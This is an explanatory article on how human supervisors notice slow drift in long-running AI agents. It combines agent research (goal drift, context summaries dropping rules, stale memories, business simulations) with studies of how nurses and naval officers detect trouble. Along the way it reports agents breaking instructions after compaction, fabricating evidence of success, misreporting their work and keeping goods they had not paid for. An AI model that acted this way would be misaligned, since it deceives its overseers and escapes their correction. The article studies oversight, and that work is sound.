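# How human supervisors detect subtle drift in long-running autonomous AI systems

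## What counts as drift, and what does a supervisor have to go on?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal, with few or no human instructions along the way. A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. In an agent, the model writes a command, other software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. Agents now write and repair programs, analyse data and operate other software, often for hours at a time. Some get worse over long stretches of work without producing an error message, and whoever is responsible for the work has to notice. This is partly a new problem about AI and partly a problem of attention that nurses and control-room crews faced long before.

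### The agent and the person responsible for it

An agent's behaviour depends on both its model and its harness, the software around the model that includes its standing instructions, tools, memory and settings. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes how a harness can become outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold at once, so the engineers added resets to the harness. Such fixes assume that a model cannot do something, and these assumptions become outdated as models improve. A supervisor who sees an agent's behaviour change may therefore be seeing the effect of a new model, an edited instruction or an old fix that no longer suits the model.

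Long jobs also outlast any single session. In one programming harness that Anthropic built, a first agent broke the job into a list of tasks, and a second worked through them one feature at a time, leaving written material for the next session to continue from. An agent that has worked for six weeks may be a series of sessions linked by notes, with no session having a full memory of how the first one worked.

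An agent's trace is the record of what it read, wrote, ran and reported. Its supervisor is the person responsible for its work who watches, samples or reviews that work instead of doing it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming agent, Claude Code, gives some idea of how much this leaves to the agent. In a typical session the person wrote about four prompts. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred, and 2,400 words of output, so a session had very roughly 40 actions and 10,000 words. Based on a language model's classification of the transcripts, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). The analysis covered only interactive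 sessions and left out the runs that nobody was steering, which are a substantial share of all use.

People can hand over increasingly long tasks to AI agents. The evaluation organisation METR tracks this by the time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest evaluations of public models in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to a press account of them, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the newest models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* begins its list of questions by correcting the common misreading that such figures describe how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people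 on the tasks they complete, so a week-long task may take an agent a working day or two. The figure is also rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The more important limit for supervision is that METR's time horizon measures how hard a single task an agent can finish, not whether it does its four-hundredth small job as carefully as its first. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and its evaluators start each run of a task independently of the others. A longer horizon also doesn't reduce the work of supervision proportionally. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) suggests that an AI needing half as many human interventions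 will probably fail in more complex ways, each of which takes more human labour to fix.

### Drift and its look-alikes

Suppose an agent maintains a company's billing program. In the first week, it reads about twelve files before each edit: the file it will change, the files that depend on it, and the relevant tests. The number gradually falls to three by the eighth week, while all the tests still pass. Then someone asks the agent to change how the program rounds tax on invoices. It makes the change correctly but never opens the file that rounds tax on refunds. Invoices and refunds now differ by a cent on some orders, and no test compares them. This example is invented, but users of a coding agent have documented a very similar real case.

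The cent is a silent defect, an error that passes the checks supplied with the task. Drift is a lasting change from baseline behaviour that harms the purpose of the work, though each step may look acceptable. Here, the drift is the eight-week change in how the agent works. The baseline is the record or memory of normal behaviour used to judge the change, in this case the twelve files from the first week. The definition of drift doesn't depend on the cause, and researchers have traced decline in long-running agents to several causes.

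A sudden fault is easier to see than drift because it happens at a particular time. If the agent deletes a settings file on Tuesday, a supervisor can see the change by comparing Tuesday with Monday. When an agent drifts, comparing today with yesterday shows almost nothing, and a supervisor has to look back at the first week, or remember it well, to see a difference.

Ordinary variation is harder to rule out, because agents vary a great deal even when nothing about them has changed. METR repeatedly ran an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The number of files read in the billing example would vary too, since correcting a spelling mistake takes one file and adding a new tax rule may take twenty. If the count had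 a standard deviation of five files, a single edit after nine reads instead of the usual twelve would be unremarkable. But the average of a week's 50 edits would have a standard error of 5/√50, or about 0.7, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 1. A fall of three files in the weekly average would therefore stand out clearly, provided that both weeks brought the same sort of work, but a supervisor who reviewed one edit at a time would miss it.

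An agent may start writing shorter summaries or naming its variables differently without doing its work any worse. Reading fewer files could also be harmless, since the agent might have built up good notes on how the program fits together. METR attributes part of agents' speed to their needing to look up fewer things than people do. A supervisor cannot tell from the file count alone whether the agent has become efficient or careless. They need to know what the reading was for, and probably also need to check some edits where the unread files mattered.

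A supervisor can therefore notice a change but fail to explain it, or explain it but not be heeded by whoever can pause the agent or alter the harness. To explain a change, people depend on a frame, the working explanation through which they interpret what they see. A supervisor who notices that the agent reads less, but whose frame is "the agent has learned the codebase", will take the change as good news. Evidence that people are good at one of these steps is not evidence that they are good at the others.

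### Rules and judgement

Instrumentation covers the tests, metrics, dashboards and alarms that report on a system by fixed rules. A test checks that a given input yields a given output, and it does so identically on every run, which no person can match. But somebody has to choose what to measure and set the limit beforehand. An alarm on files read per edit would have caught the billing agent's drift by about the fourth week, but nobody set one because there was no reason to count files while the agent was reading twelve.

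Passing tests still carry a lot of weight as evidence. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic counted a session as a verified success only if there was at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. That is sensible for counting sessions, but tests cover only part of what people want from the work. METR found in follow-up research that agents score substantially lower when their work is judged holistically rather than by algorithm. This gap shows how much room there is for work to get worse while the automatic score holds steady, though it isn't direct evidence of drift.

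A person who judges can use whatever turns out to matter, including things nobody listed in advance: the purpose of the program, last month's complaint from a customer, an edit that seems thin. The price is inconsistency. Many organisations combine the two. When METR checks whether agents have earned their scores by exploiting a loophole, keyword searches and language models flag suspicious runs, people flag others, and several human reviewers then decide. (A language model reading traces fits neither description neatly, since it follows no fixed rule and is not a person either.)

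Some of what a human reviewer picks up is tacit, meaning that the reviewer notices something is wrong before being able to say which signs show it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi built *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) on the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example is that most people can recognize an acquaintance's face in a crowd but can't say which features they rely on to do it. Similarly, the billing agent's supervisor might feel in week five that the edits have become shallow, and find the falling count only later, when going through the traces. From then on the sign is explicit and a dashboard can track it. A tacit impression may also be mistaken, and the strength of the feeling is poor evidence either way, so it is more important to know how often such impressions are right.

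### Sensitivity and the willingness to speak up

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar engineering in the 1950s, gives a way to score a supervisor's judgments. Flagging a week in which the agent is drifting is a hit, failing to flag it is a miss, and flagging a week without drift is a false alarm. The base rate is how often drift occurs. For example, two supervisors might review the same traces from 100 weeks, 10 of which contain drift.

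| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 10 weeks with drift) | 8 | 4 |
| Misses | 2 | 6 |
| False alarms (of 90 sound weeks) | 30 | 2 |
| Sound weeks left alone | 60 | 88 |
| Share of flags that were right | 8 of 38 | 4 of 6 |
| d-prime | 1.3 | 1.8 |

According to the theory, each week leaves the supervisor with an impression of how wrong things look. These impressions follow a bell curve around one average in sound weeks and around a higher average in drifting weeks. The supervisor speaks up when the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, which d-prime expresses in standard deviations, assuming that both curves are equally wide. The threshold reflects the supervisor's willingness to speak up, and it can move without any change in what they perceive.

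The calculation needs only the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. For A, the hit rate is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is 30/90, or 0.33, so d′ = 0.84 − (−0.43) = 1.27. For B, the hit rate is 0.40 and the false-alarm rate is 2/90, or 0.022, so d′ = −0.25 − (−2.01) = 1.76.

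B tells drifting weeks from sound ones better than A does, but still misses six of the ten drifting weeks because B's threshold for flagging is too high. If B flagged a third of the sound weeks, as A does, B would catch about nine drifting weeks in ten with the same sensitivity. If A had B's threshold, A would catch about two in ten. B mostly needs a reason, or permission, to speak up sooner, rather than training to see drift better.

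A catches four more drifting weeks than B but raises 28 more false alarms, so A is the better choice for a company if a miss is more than seven times as harmful as a false alarm. Overall accuracy is a bad guide because a supervisor who never raised a concern would be right in 90 weeks, compared with 92 for B and 68 for A.

The share of flags that are right also depends on how often drift occurs. If it occurs in one week in a hundred, and both supervisors are just as good at spotting it and just as ready to raise a flag as before, only about one in 42 of A's flags would be right, and about one in six or seven of B's. Colleagues who act on those flags might reasonably conclude that A has become unreliable, although A has not changed.

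Scores like these are also hard to obtain for real supervisors. With only ten drifting weeks, each d-prime in the example has a standard error of about half a unit, as large as the gap between A and B, so a real record of this length could not establish which of them was better at detecting drift. Calculating the scores also requires knowing which weeks had drift. An experimenter who planted the faults knows this, but in ordinary work a miss usually goes unlogged, and a supervisor who missed six cases out of ten may sincerely believe they missed none.

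## How do long-running agents get worse over time?

A language model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change while it works as an agent. If an agent handles the same request worse in week eight than in week one, the cause must be the text it reads, the files and services it works on, or something the operator has changed. The text changes most. Every command, result and message is added to the context, which the model reads before each step, so the original instructions make up less and less of it.

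### Goals that give way to habit

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund for *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. The standing instructions set a goal of either profit or low carbon emissions, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two. The agents then received emails and news articles that pushed for the other goal but never ordered them to switch. The drift score measured how far the share of available money invested in stocks that fit the assigned goal fell below the share in an undisturbed run, so a fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93. The drift almost disappeared when the instructions told the agents to pursue profit and completely ignore emissions.

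A harder test told agents to pursue profit for a while as a means to the emissions goal, then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted after only 16 trading quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Claude 3.5 Haiku also bought almost no wrong stocks, but the longer the profit phase had lasted, the more of its old stocks it failed to sell. A supervisor reading its orders would have found nearly all of them correct, because its error was failing to place sell orders.

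To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. Drift therefore seems to come more from agents copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour than from losing track of an instruction given much earlier, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

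In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the original pressure, these models barely drifted over 30 steps. The researchers then gave them the history of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted and let them continue for ten steps. Several carried on in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 held to the goal consistently across the different versions of the test. Some models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held, much as Haiku had. Newer models rarely start to drift in this simulation, but many will continue a drift already in their history, and a supervisor may miss this because an agent that copies its recent history looks consistent.

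### Summaries that leave out the rules

Most harnesses compact the context before it reaches its limit. A model summarises the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary without the earlier history. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied what gets lost. In one task, agents had to rebuild a command-line program from its behaviour and documentation under three rules: no copying the original, no wrapping it, and no internet access. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Part of this rise may come from a change in the mix of models, because only runs with frequent compaction reach a thirtieth summary, and models differ in how much they omit. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules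 per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Task scores showed little of this. For the two models with context windows of about a million tokens that compacted often enough to compare, scores were nearly the same whether compaction came early or late. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule that a user typed exists only in the conversation. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

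The program-rebuilding runs can't show whether losing a rule changes what an agent does, because the agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this more directly on seven models. Each agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, did other work, and then received a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule with the full history in view, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. In a closer check of 81 compacted runs, agents never broke the rule in the 18 runs where the summary kept it, and broke it in 40% of the other 63. Chen also edited the summaries given to one model, GLM-5.1, which broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back.

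The 30% reflects very short summaries. When Chen cut the permitted length from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%. But more careful prompting may not be enough. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% of safety rules after one round of compaction and 10% after five, even when prompted to preserve them. In Chen's test, violations rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies but only 6 for norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as protecting customer data. Violations did not rise for policies placed in standing instructions that the harness preserved.

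Suppose the billing agent's supervisor told it to ask before changing any file that handles refunds, and after a compaction it stops asking. The tests still pass, the work continues at its usual pace, and the summary reads like a good progress report. The only visible sign of a problem is that the agent has stopped asking, which the supervisor may mistake for growing competence.

### Early mistakes and outdated notes

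Some runs go wrong early, but the first visible sign of trouble appears much later. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of command-line tasks by seven models in three harnesses. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked each run for the mistake that decided the outcome and for the first visible sign of trouble. The median run was 27 steps long. The decisive mistake came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign at a median of around step 16. The most common cause, in 31% of the runs, was an assumption the agent had not checked.

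In one case, an agent built on GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent then built an entire website in the wrong place. Anyone who checked at step 15 would have seen pages of competent work. The first error appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the work to the project's history.

Mistakes alone don't distinguish failed runs from successful ones, since 71% of the successful runs also contained at least one. But agents acted on at least one warning sign in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones, counting only the steps before recovery became impossible. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent eventually fabricated evidence of success. Zhao and colleagues also had another model read partial traces and judge whether a run was already lost. It caught 18% of the lost runs when given only the task's name,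 and 29% when also given the requirements. The tasks were short and the models are mostly from 2025, so the step numbers don't apply to a job lasting six weeks.

An early mistake can also grow into an obvious failure. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation of running a vending machine, a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, and so failed to restock the machine. It then emailed imaginary executives about a system failure, announced that the business had closed, and protested when the simulation kept charging fees. The run lasted about 18 simulated days.

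Outdated memory works in a similar way, except that the first belief was once true. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a method for retiring such memories, describes a chain in which one memory supports a second, which the agent uses to reach a third. The billing agent might note in week two that invoices and refunds share a rounding function. It concludes that testing invoices covers both, and from then on runs only the invoice tests. In week five, a programmer splits the function in two. If someone then corrects the first note, the agent will still run only the invoice tests.

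An agent can have excellent recall and still rely on outdated memories. *STALE* (2026) therefore tests whether agents notice that a new fact has made an old memory obsolete when the two share little wording. A supervisor won't find the error by checking the agent's statements against its notes, because the two will agree. Only comparing the notes with the current program will reveal it. The agent also looks efficient because it no longer rereads material already covered in its notes.

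### A world that moves on

An agent's instructions may stay the same while prices, suppliers and software tools change around it. Simulated businesses test how well agents cope with such changes. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a simulated year to make money. According to Epoch AI's description of the benchmark, suppliers try to take advantage of the agent, deliveries are late or fail, and customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra ranked first in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

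These figures show that agents could earn much more, but a final balance doesn't show whether an agent drifted or had a mediocre strategy all along. An agent that earned $40 a day all year would finish with $15,100, and so would one that earned $60 a day in the first half and $20 a day in the second. The second agent's balance would still rise every day. A balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, which came second, kept goods it had not paid for.

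A falling balance can mislead supervisors too. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), agents run a simulated company. In Claude Fable 5's best run, the company's cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 as the agent spent on product development and new customers, but it finished at $12.6 million. A supervisor relying on an alert for falling cash might have stopped the run in the first month.

Results also vary a great deal between runs. *Business Arena* (Pan et al., 2026) ran 15 models ten times each in the same simulated marketplace, and 51% of the runs finished below the starting capital of $80,000. Only four models kept their capital intact in every run. A supervisor usually sees just one run, so a bad quarter could be poor luck, a weak strategy or real decline. Some newer benchmarks, such as *AutoVend* (2026), therefore also examine how performance changes over time.

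An agent's results can get worse because the world changes, even if its own behaviour stays the same. For example, it may keep ordering from the same supplier, as instructed, while the supplier raises its prices a little each month. A supervisor who only compared the trace with the instructions would find nothing wrong, so they also need to check for outside changes such as the rising prices.

### A new model or a changed harness

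The operator can also make an agent worse while trying to improve it. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of their tasks in one harness and 40% in another, and that GPT-5 ranged from 34% to 45%. A newer model may not perform better either. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 on Vending-Bench 2, while Opus 5 averaged $11,182. That gap is smaller than the margin of about $2,100 that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5 alone.

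Changing a minor part of a harness can also make an agent perform worse. When Salle and colleagues had a smaller, cheaper model write the summaries, GPT-5.4's score for replicating research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before. An operator who made this change to save money would still see the same agent running on the same main model.

Changes to instructions may fail to take effect. Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the standing instructions after 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently stayed with the old goal. A supervisor would see correct instructions in the harness and familiar behaviour in the trace, and might not notice that they no longer match. If the model's provider makes a change, the supervisor may not know about it, as users of Claude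 and GPT-4o have found.

### How often it happens in practice

Most of this evidence comes from experiments, but *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined real use, covering 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects between September 2024 and April 2026. A language model searched the logs for episodes in which a user corrected the agent or objected to its work, and a second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support. This left 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

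Agents broke an explicit instruction in 38% of the episodes and misreported their own work in 23%. The researchers' model attributed only 4% to lost context, against 36% to agents not following an instruction they had clearly received. Forgetting therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of everyday problems. But most sessions were short, with a median of three user messages in code editors and five at the command line, and a chat log may not show whether a rule had dropped out of the context.

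After a session with at least one episode of trouble, the chance of another in the project's next session was 52%, compared with 34% otherwise. Uncorrected notes or instructions could explain this pattern, but so could a difficult project or a user who objects readily. Over the months, the number of episodes per user message fell, while a growing share of episodes involved violated instructions or false reports. The models and users also changed during this time, so the trend isn't evidence that any individual agent deteriorated.

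Another limitation that matters for drift is that Tang and colleagues could count only the faults that users noticed and mentioned, so the study can't show what happened to faults that nobody challenged. Where the logs showed a resolution, the user had to push back in 91% of cases, and the agent corrected itself in just 3%.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that detectable drift emerged after a median of 73 interactions, but this figure reflects the assumptions behind 847 simulated workflows and does not estimate how soon, or how often, deployed agents drift. Rath simulated multi-agent systems and scored their behaviour with an index of 12 measures, including the order in which agents use tools and the length of their output. The onset of drift depends on the assumed rate of decline and on the threshold, a difficulty that statistical drift detectors share. Rath's method sets the threshold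 at 0.75, while the result of 73 interactions uses 0.85. If the index starts at 0.94, as in Rath's control group, and loses 0.08 every 50 interactions, the early rate in the simulation, it crosses 0.85 after about 56 interactions and 0.75 after about 119.

### Steps that look gradual

Only some of these routes produce gradual change. An agent that copies its own habits can move a little further from its goal with each step, and a market can shift by a few cents a week. The others mostly begin at a definite moment, when a summary omits a rule, an agent makes a false assumption, a programmer's edit makes a note untrue, or an operator installs a new model.

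A sudden change like this can still look gradual because its effects appear late and irregularly. Suppose a compaction on Monday removes the billing agent's rule about refund files, and the rule matters in one edit out of 20. At 50 edits a week, the first violation will come after about two working days on average. A supervisor who reads a random tenth of the edits will see a violation about once every four weeks. By then, several more compactions may have removed other information, and the supervisor will remember the agent as having slowly become careless.

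Averaging also makes sudden losses look gradual. Salle and colleagues' curve of lost rules rises steadily, but it combines many runs, and in any single run a rule is either in the summary or missing from it. A dashboard that averages 30 agents would show the same kind of slope if each agent suddenly lost a rule on a different day.

A step change happens at a specific time, even when its effects look gradual, unlike a habit that built up over hundreds of similar edits. The supervisor may find it in the trace or in the operator's record of changes.

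## What do experienced operators notice before they can explain it?

A supervisor who suspects that an agent has got worse can search its trace for the point where it changed, but a passing test won't prompt that suspicion. *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) examines how such suspicions begin in other kinds of work, drawing mostly on interviews with people who need to spot trouble early, including nurses, firefighters, weather forecasters and naval officers. The paper distinguishes detecting a problem, which means first becoming concerned that events are taking a bad turn, from identifying it, which means being able to say what is wrong.

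Psychologists had mostly studied the later stages of problem solving, because laboratory experimenters usually give participants a problem instead of leaving them to detect one. Accounts of software failures also often leave out how the problem was detected. When Allspaw (2018) presented the paper to software engineers, he quoted an incident report in which an engineer simply "noticed anomalies" on a dashboard.

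### Two nurses and one baby

In the paper's main example, an experienced neonatal intensive care nurse was training a new one, who was near the end of her orientation and already looking after babies herself. Towards the end of a shift, the experienced nurse walked past an incubator and the baby caught her eye. His colour was off, his skin was mottled and his belly was slightly rounded. The chart showed an unstable temperature. His heel was still bleeding from a blood sample taken several minutes earlier. The experienced nurse asked how he was doing, and the trainee said he seemed sleepy.

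The experienced nurse went straight to a doctor and said they were in big trouble with this baby. The doctor started antibiotics and ordered cultures. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

The trainee had noticed the baby's temperature drop at each of four readings, and had turned up the heat in the incubator because she thought the baby was getting cold. Her instructor thought it was getting sick. Klein and colleagues think the trainee could probably have told mottled skin from normal skin, but she lacked an alternative explanation connecting the skin colour, the belly, the bleeding and the temperature.

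Her response may also have made the problem harder to see. Each time she turned up the heat, she dealt with the latest reading and could treat the task as finished without asking what had caused it. The billing agent's supervisor could make the same mistake by correcting a one-cent difference by hand, and another a week later, without asking why the agent had started producing them.

### When a reading becomes a discrepancy

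The fullest earlier account of detection was a model that Cowan published in a management journal in 1986. In this model, people compare what they observe with what they want. Small discrepancies build up until their total passes a threshold, at which point the person notices them and decides whether they amount to a problem. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the discrepancies, and θ is the threshold, the person notices when

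d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ > θ

On this model, the experienced nurse either added up the discrepancies faster than the trainee or had a lower threshold. Klein and colleagues object that most of those discrepancies didn't exist for the trainee. Someone who thinks the baby is tired won't see sleepiness as a discrepancy, and someone who thinks heat will fix a low temperature will see it as a minor one. The size of each discrepancy, d, depends on the observer's frame, so the model leaves out the hardest part of detection, which is recognizing that a reading matters.

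They also argue that people mainly compare what they see with what they expect, and less with what they want. The billing agent's supervisor wants the tests to pass, and they do. Only a supervisor who expected the agent to open the refund file would find it odd that it didn't.

Klein and colleagues suggest that someone who has not been alerted by small discrepancies is probably explaining them away, and becoming more committed to the current frame each time. Doubt would then stay low, or even fall, until the frame suddenly collapsed. They predict that conclusive evidence will have less effect on someone who has already explained away a series of minor anomalies. They did not test this, but if it is true, slow drift is dangerous both because its steps are small and because excusing each harmless-looking step makes the supervisor more likely to excuse the next.

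However, they go too far in rejecting Cowan's model. They write that none of their cases fit it, but they also describe people who became concerned because several anomalies pointed the same way, a strategy they call consistent with the model. They also chose mostly cases with subtle signs, which suit their own account.

Other research on neonatal nurses found that they act on something close to a threshold. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed 19 nurses about necrotising enterocolitis, in which part of a newborn's bowel becomes infected and dies. Nearly every sign of the disease has an innocent explanation when it occurs alone. After one or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly, an experienced nurse would begin to suspect the disease and look for more. If two or more of these appeared together with signs of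 infection, the nurse would usually call a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as visible blood in the stool, meant calling a doctor immediately. Adding up signs therefore seems to work well once a nurse has the disease in mind, but Cowan's model doesn't explain how a nurse first comes to think of it.

### How a frame changes

Klein and colleagues' own explanation is the data/frame account, in which people use data to construct a frame, and the frame then determines what they treat as data and where they look next. Making sense of a situation takes several forms, which the billing agent's supervisor might go through as follows.

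The supervisor starts with the frame "the agent has learned the codebase". They elaborate it when they notice that edits now take less time, which seems to confirm it. They preserve it when a customer complains about a missing cent and they blame currency conversion. They question it when they see that the agent never opened the refund file, and wonder whether it knows what the file contains. They can then look for evidence that would distinguish this frame from a rival one, "the agent has stopped checking". If the agent has learned the codebase, its notes should describe the refund file correctly. If the notes are wrong, the supervisor replaces the frame, and the shorter editing times, which had seemed like good news, now look like a sign that the agent has stopped checking.

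In this account, detection is mainly the moment when people start to question their understanding of the situation. Strong evidence can make anyone do this. In one naval exercise, a cruiser's crew expected an attack by about 40 aircraft and took the first six for its leading group. Then more than 30 appeared from another direction, and even someone without expertise could see on the radar that the six had been a distraction. By then, the cruiser could no longer intercept the main attack at a safe distance.

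A person seems to need the new frame to recognise a subtle sign, but also to need the sign to doubt the old frame. Klein and colleagues answer that recognising the sign and changing the frame may be a single act. For the experienced nurse, seeing the skin as mottled was already seeing a baby in trouble, with no separate step of working out what the colour meant. This may well describe how detection feels, but it is difficult to test. If the two are a single event, no experiment can show that one caused the other, and the account can't predict which of two supervisors will notice a sign unless someone measures their expectations beforehand.

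### Trends and things that fail to happen

Many of the signs in these cases were changes, which people could miss while the level was still acceptable. No single reading would have shown the trend in the baby's four falling temperatures. If the trainee was adding heat between readings, the trend was also worse than it looked, because the baby was cooling despite the extra heat. Anaesthesia researchers have described a "going sour" pattern in which a patient slowly deteriorates and nobody notices, because each symptom means little by itself. Klein and colleagues found that people also responded when a decline sped up.

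The drawback of watching rates of change is that they are noisier than the averages behind them. For the billing agent, the weekly average of files read per edit had a standard error of about 0.7, and the change from one week to the next had a standard error of about 1. The change in that change combines three weekly averages, with the middle one counted twice, so its standard error is about 1.7 (0.7 × √6). A supervisor who reacts every time a decline seems to speed up may therefore get earlier warnings, but will also raise many more false alarms.

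The absence of an expected event can be as informative as a trend. During the 1991 Gulf War, a US Navy commander aboard a cruiser received a report that Iraqi forces had fired an Exocet missile in the ship's general direction. The commander prepared the crew to defend the ship, then noticed that no other vessel was sending messages about a missile, though ships in the area should have detected it and warned one another. The commander correctly concluded that the report was probably wrong and turned to other matters, but kept the defences ready.

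The strength of this kind of evidence depends on how likely the expected event was. Suppose three other ships each had a 90% chance of reporting a real missile. If they failed independently, all three would stay silent only once in a thousand times, but this would happen far more often if a single radio fault could silence them all. Keeping the defences ready was a sensible precaution against such a fault.

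Missing events matter a great deal with agents because a trace records only what an agent did. It has no entry for the permission requests the billing agent stopped making or the sell orders Claude 3.5 Haiku never placed. A supervisor can find such gaps only by comparing the trace with a list of expected events, whether written down or remembered.

### Expertise, stance and attention

Klein and colleagues name expertise as one of three main influences on whether a person catches subtle signs. It helps people make finer distinctions, recognize what is typical, anticipate what should come next, and judge how far to trust their instruments. Nuclear control room operators, for example, need to know which sensors are faulty before they can interpret a display.

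Stance is a person's attitude to the work, which can range from denying that anything could go wrong to overreacting to every small change. Skilled weather forecasters begin by looking for the "problem of the day", the unsettled part of the weather that will need close watching, while less skilled ones more often try only to produce the best estimate. In half of the neonatal incidents, the nurse was already alert, which helped her see what the early signs meant. This figure is hard to interpret because nobody recorded how often nurses were just as alert when nothing was wrong. Interviews about memorable incidents can't show whether an alert stance makes people better at telling real problems from harmless variation or only makes them more willing to speak up.

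Expertise and stance affect detection by changing what a person scans, keeps watching and ignores. Klein and colleagues suspected that people given a computer's appraisal of a situation would be slower to detect early trouble than people who had to form their own. They cite earlier experiments in which people missed flaws in a computer's proposed solution, and others in which people handled difficult cases better when the computer criticised their work instead. An agent's progress report is such an appraisal. A supervisor who reads "tax rounding updated, all tests pass" before opening the trace already has a frame supplied by the agent.

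### Signs missing from the textbooks

The story of the two nurses comes from research that Crandall and Getchell-Reiter published in 1993. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes the neonatal nurses in that research, who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive but at first could not explain how. The researchers therefore asked about specific incidents. In this type of interview, the interviewer establishes a timeline and then asks what the person saw and thought at each point, because people are often wrong about the reasons for their own decisions. The nurses' answers revealed a range of signs, some not yet in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who relied on general medical training might have found them reassuring.

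A follow-up study with nurses from another hospital confirmed the findings, which the researchers turned into a training programme for new nurses. This is good evidence that practitioners can learn to explain what they detect tacitly, and that instruments or textbooks can lag behind what they know. But agreement between nurses at two hospitals shows only that they rely on the same signs, not how many of the babies with those signs turn out to be infected.

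Expertise also includes knowing when a sign matters. Militello found that nursing texts often listed the signs of necrotising enterocolitis without separating early ones from late ones. The nurses' accounts contained 117 stages, each beginning with a change in how the nurse saw the situation, which Militello sorted into four levels of concern. Nurses mentioned that the baby's girth had increased in 45% of the stages at the second level, but in only 19% at the highest. A swelling belly therefore seems to matter most while the nurse is still unsure, and a list that ranked signs by severity could easily put it near the bottom.

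### Explaining the evidence away

Experienced people sometimes have good reason to reject a reading. In another of Klein and colleagues' cases, a nurse received an unusually large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaking. A quick test put the baby's blood sugar between 45 and 90, and only a result below 45 would have called for a laboratory test. The nurse didn't believe the reading and repeated the test several times, wondering whether the strips were faulty or whether she had rinsed off the blood wrongly. Eventually she asked a visiting laboratory worker to run a laboratory test, which gave 25.

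This nurse kept to her interpretation even though an instrument repeatedly contradicted it, and she was right. If the laboratory result had been 70, the same behaviour would look like stubbornness. It was reasonable because she had specific doubts about the instrument and looked for a different test that could have proved her wrong.

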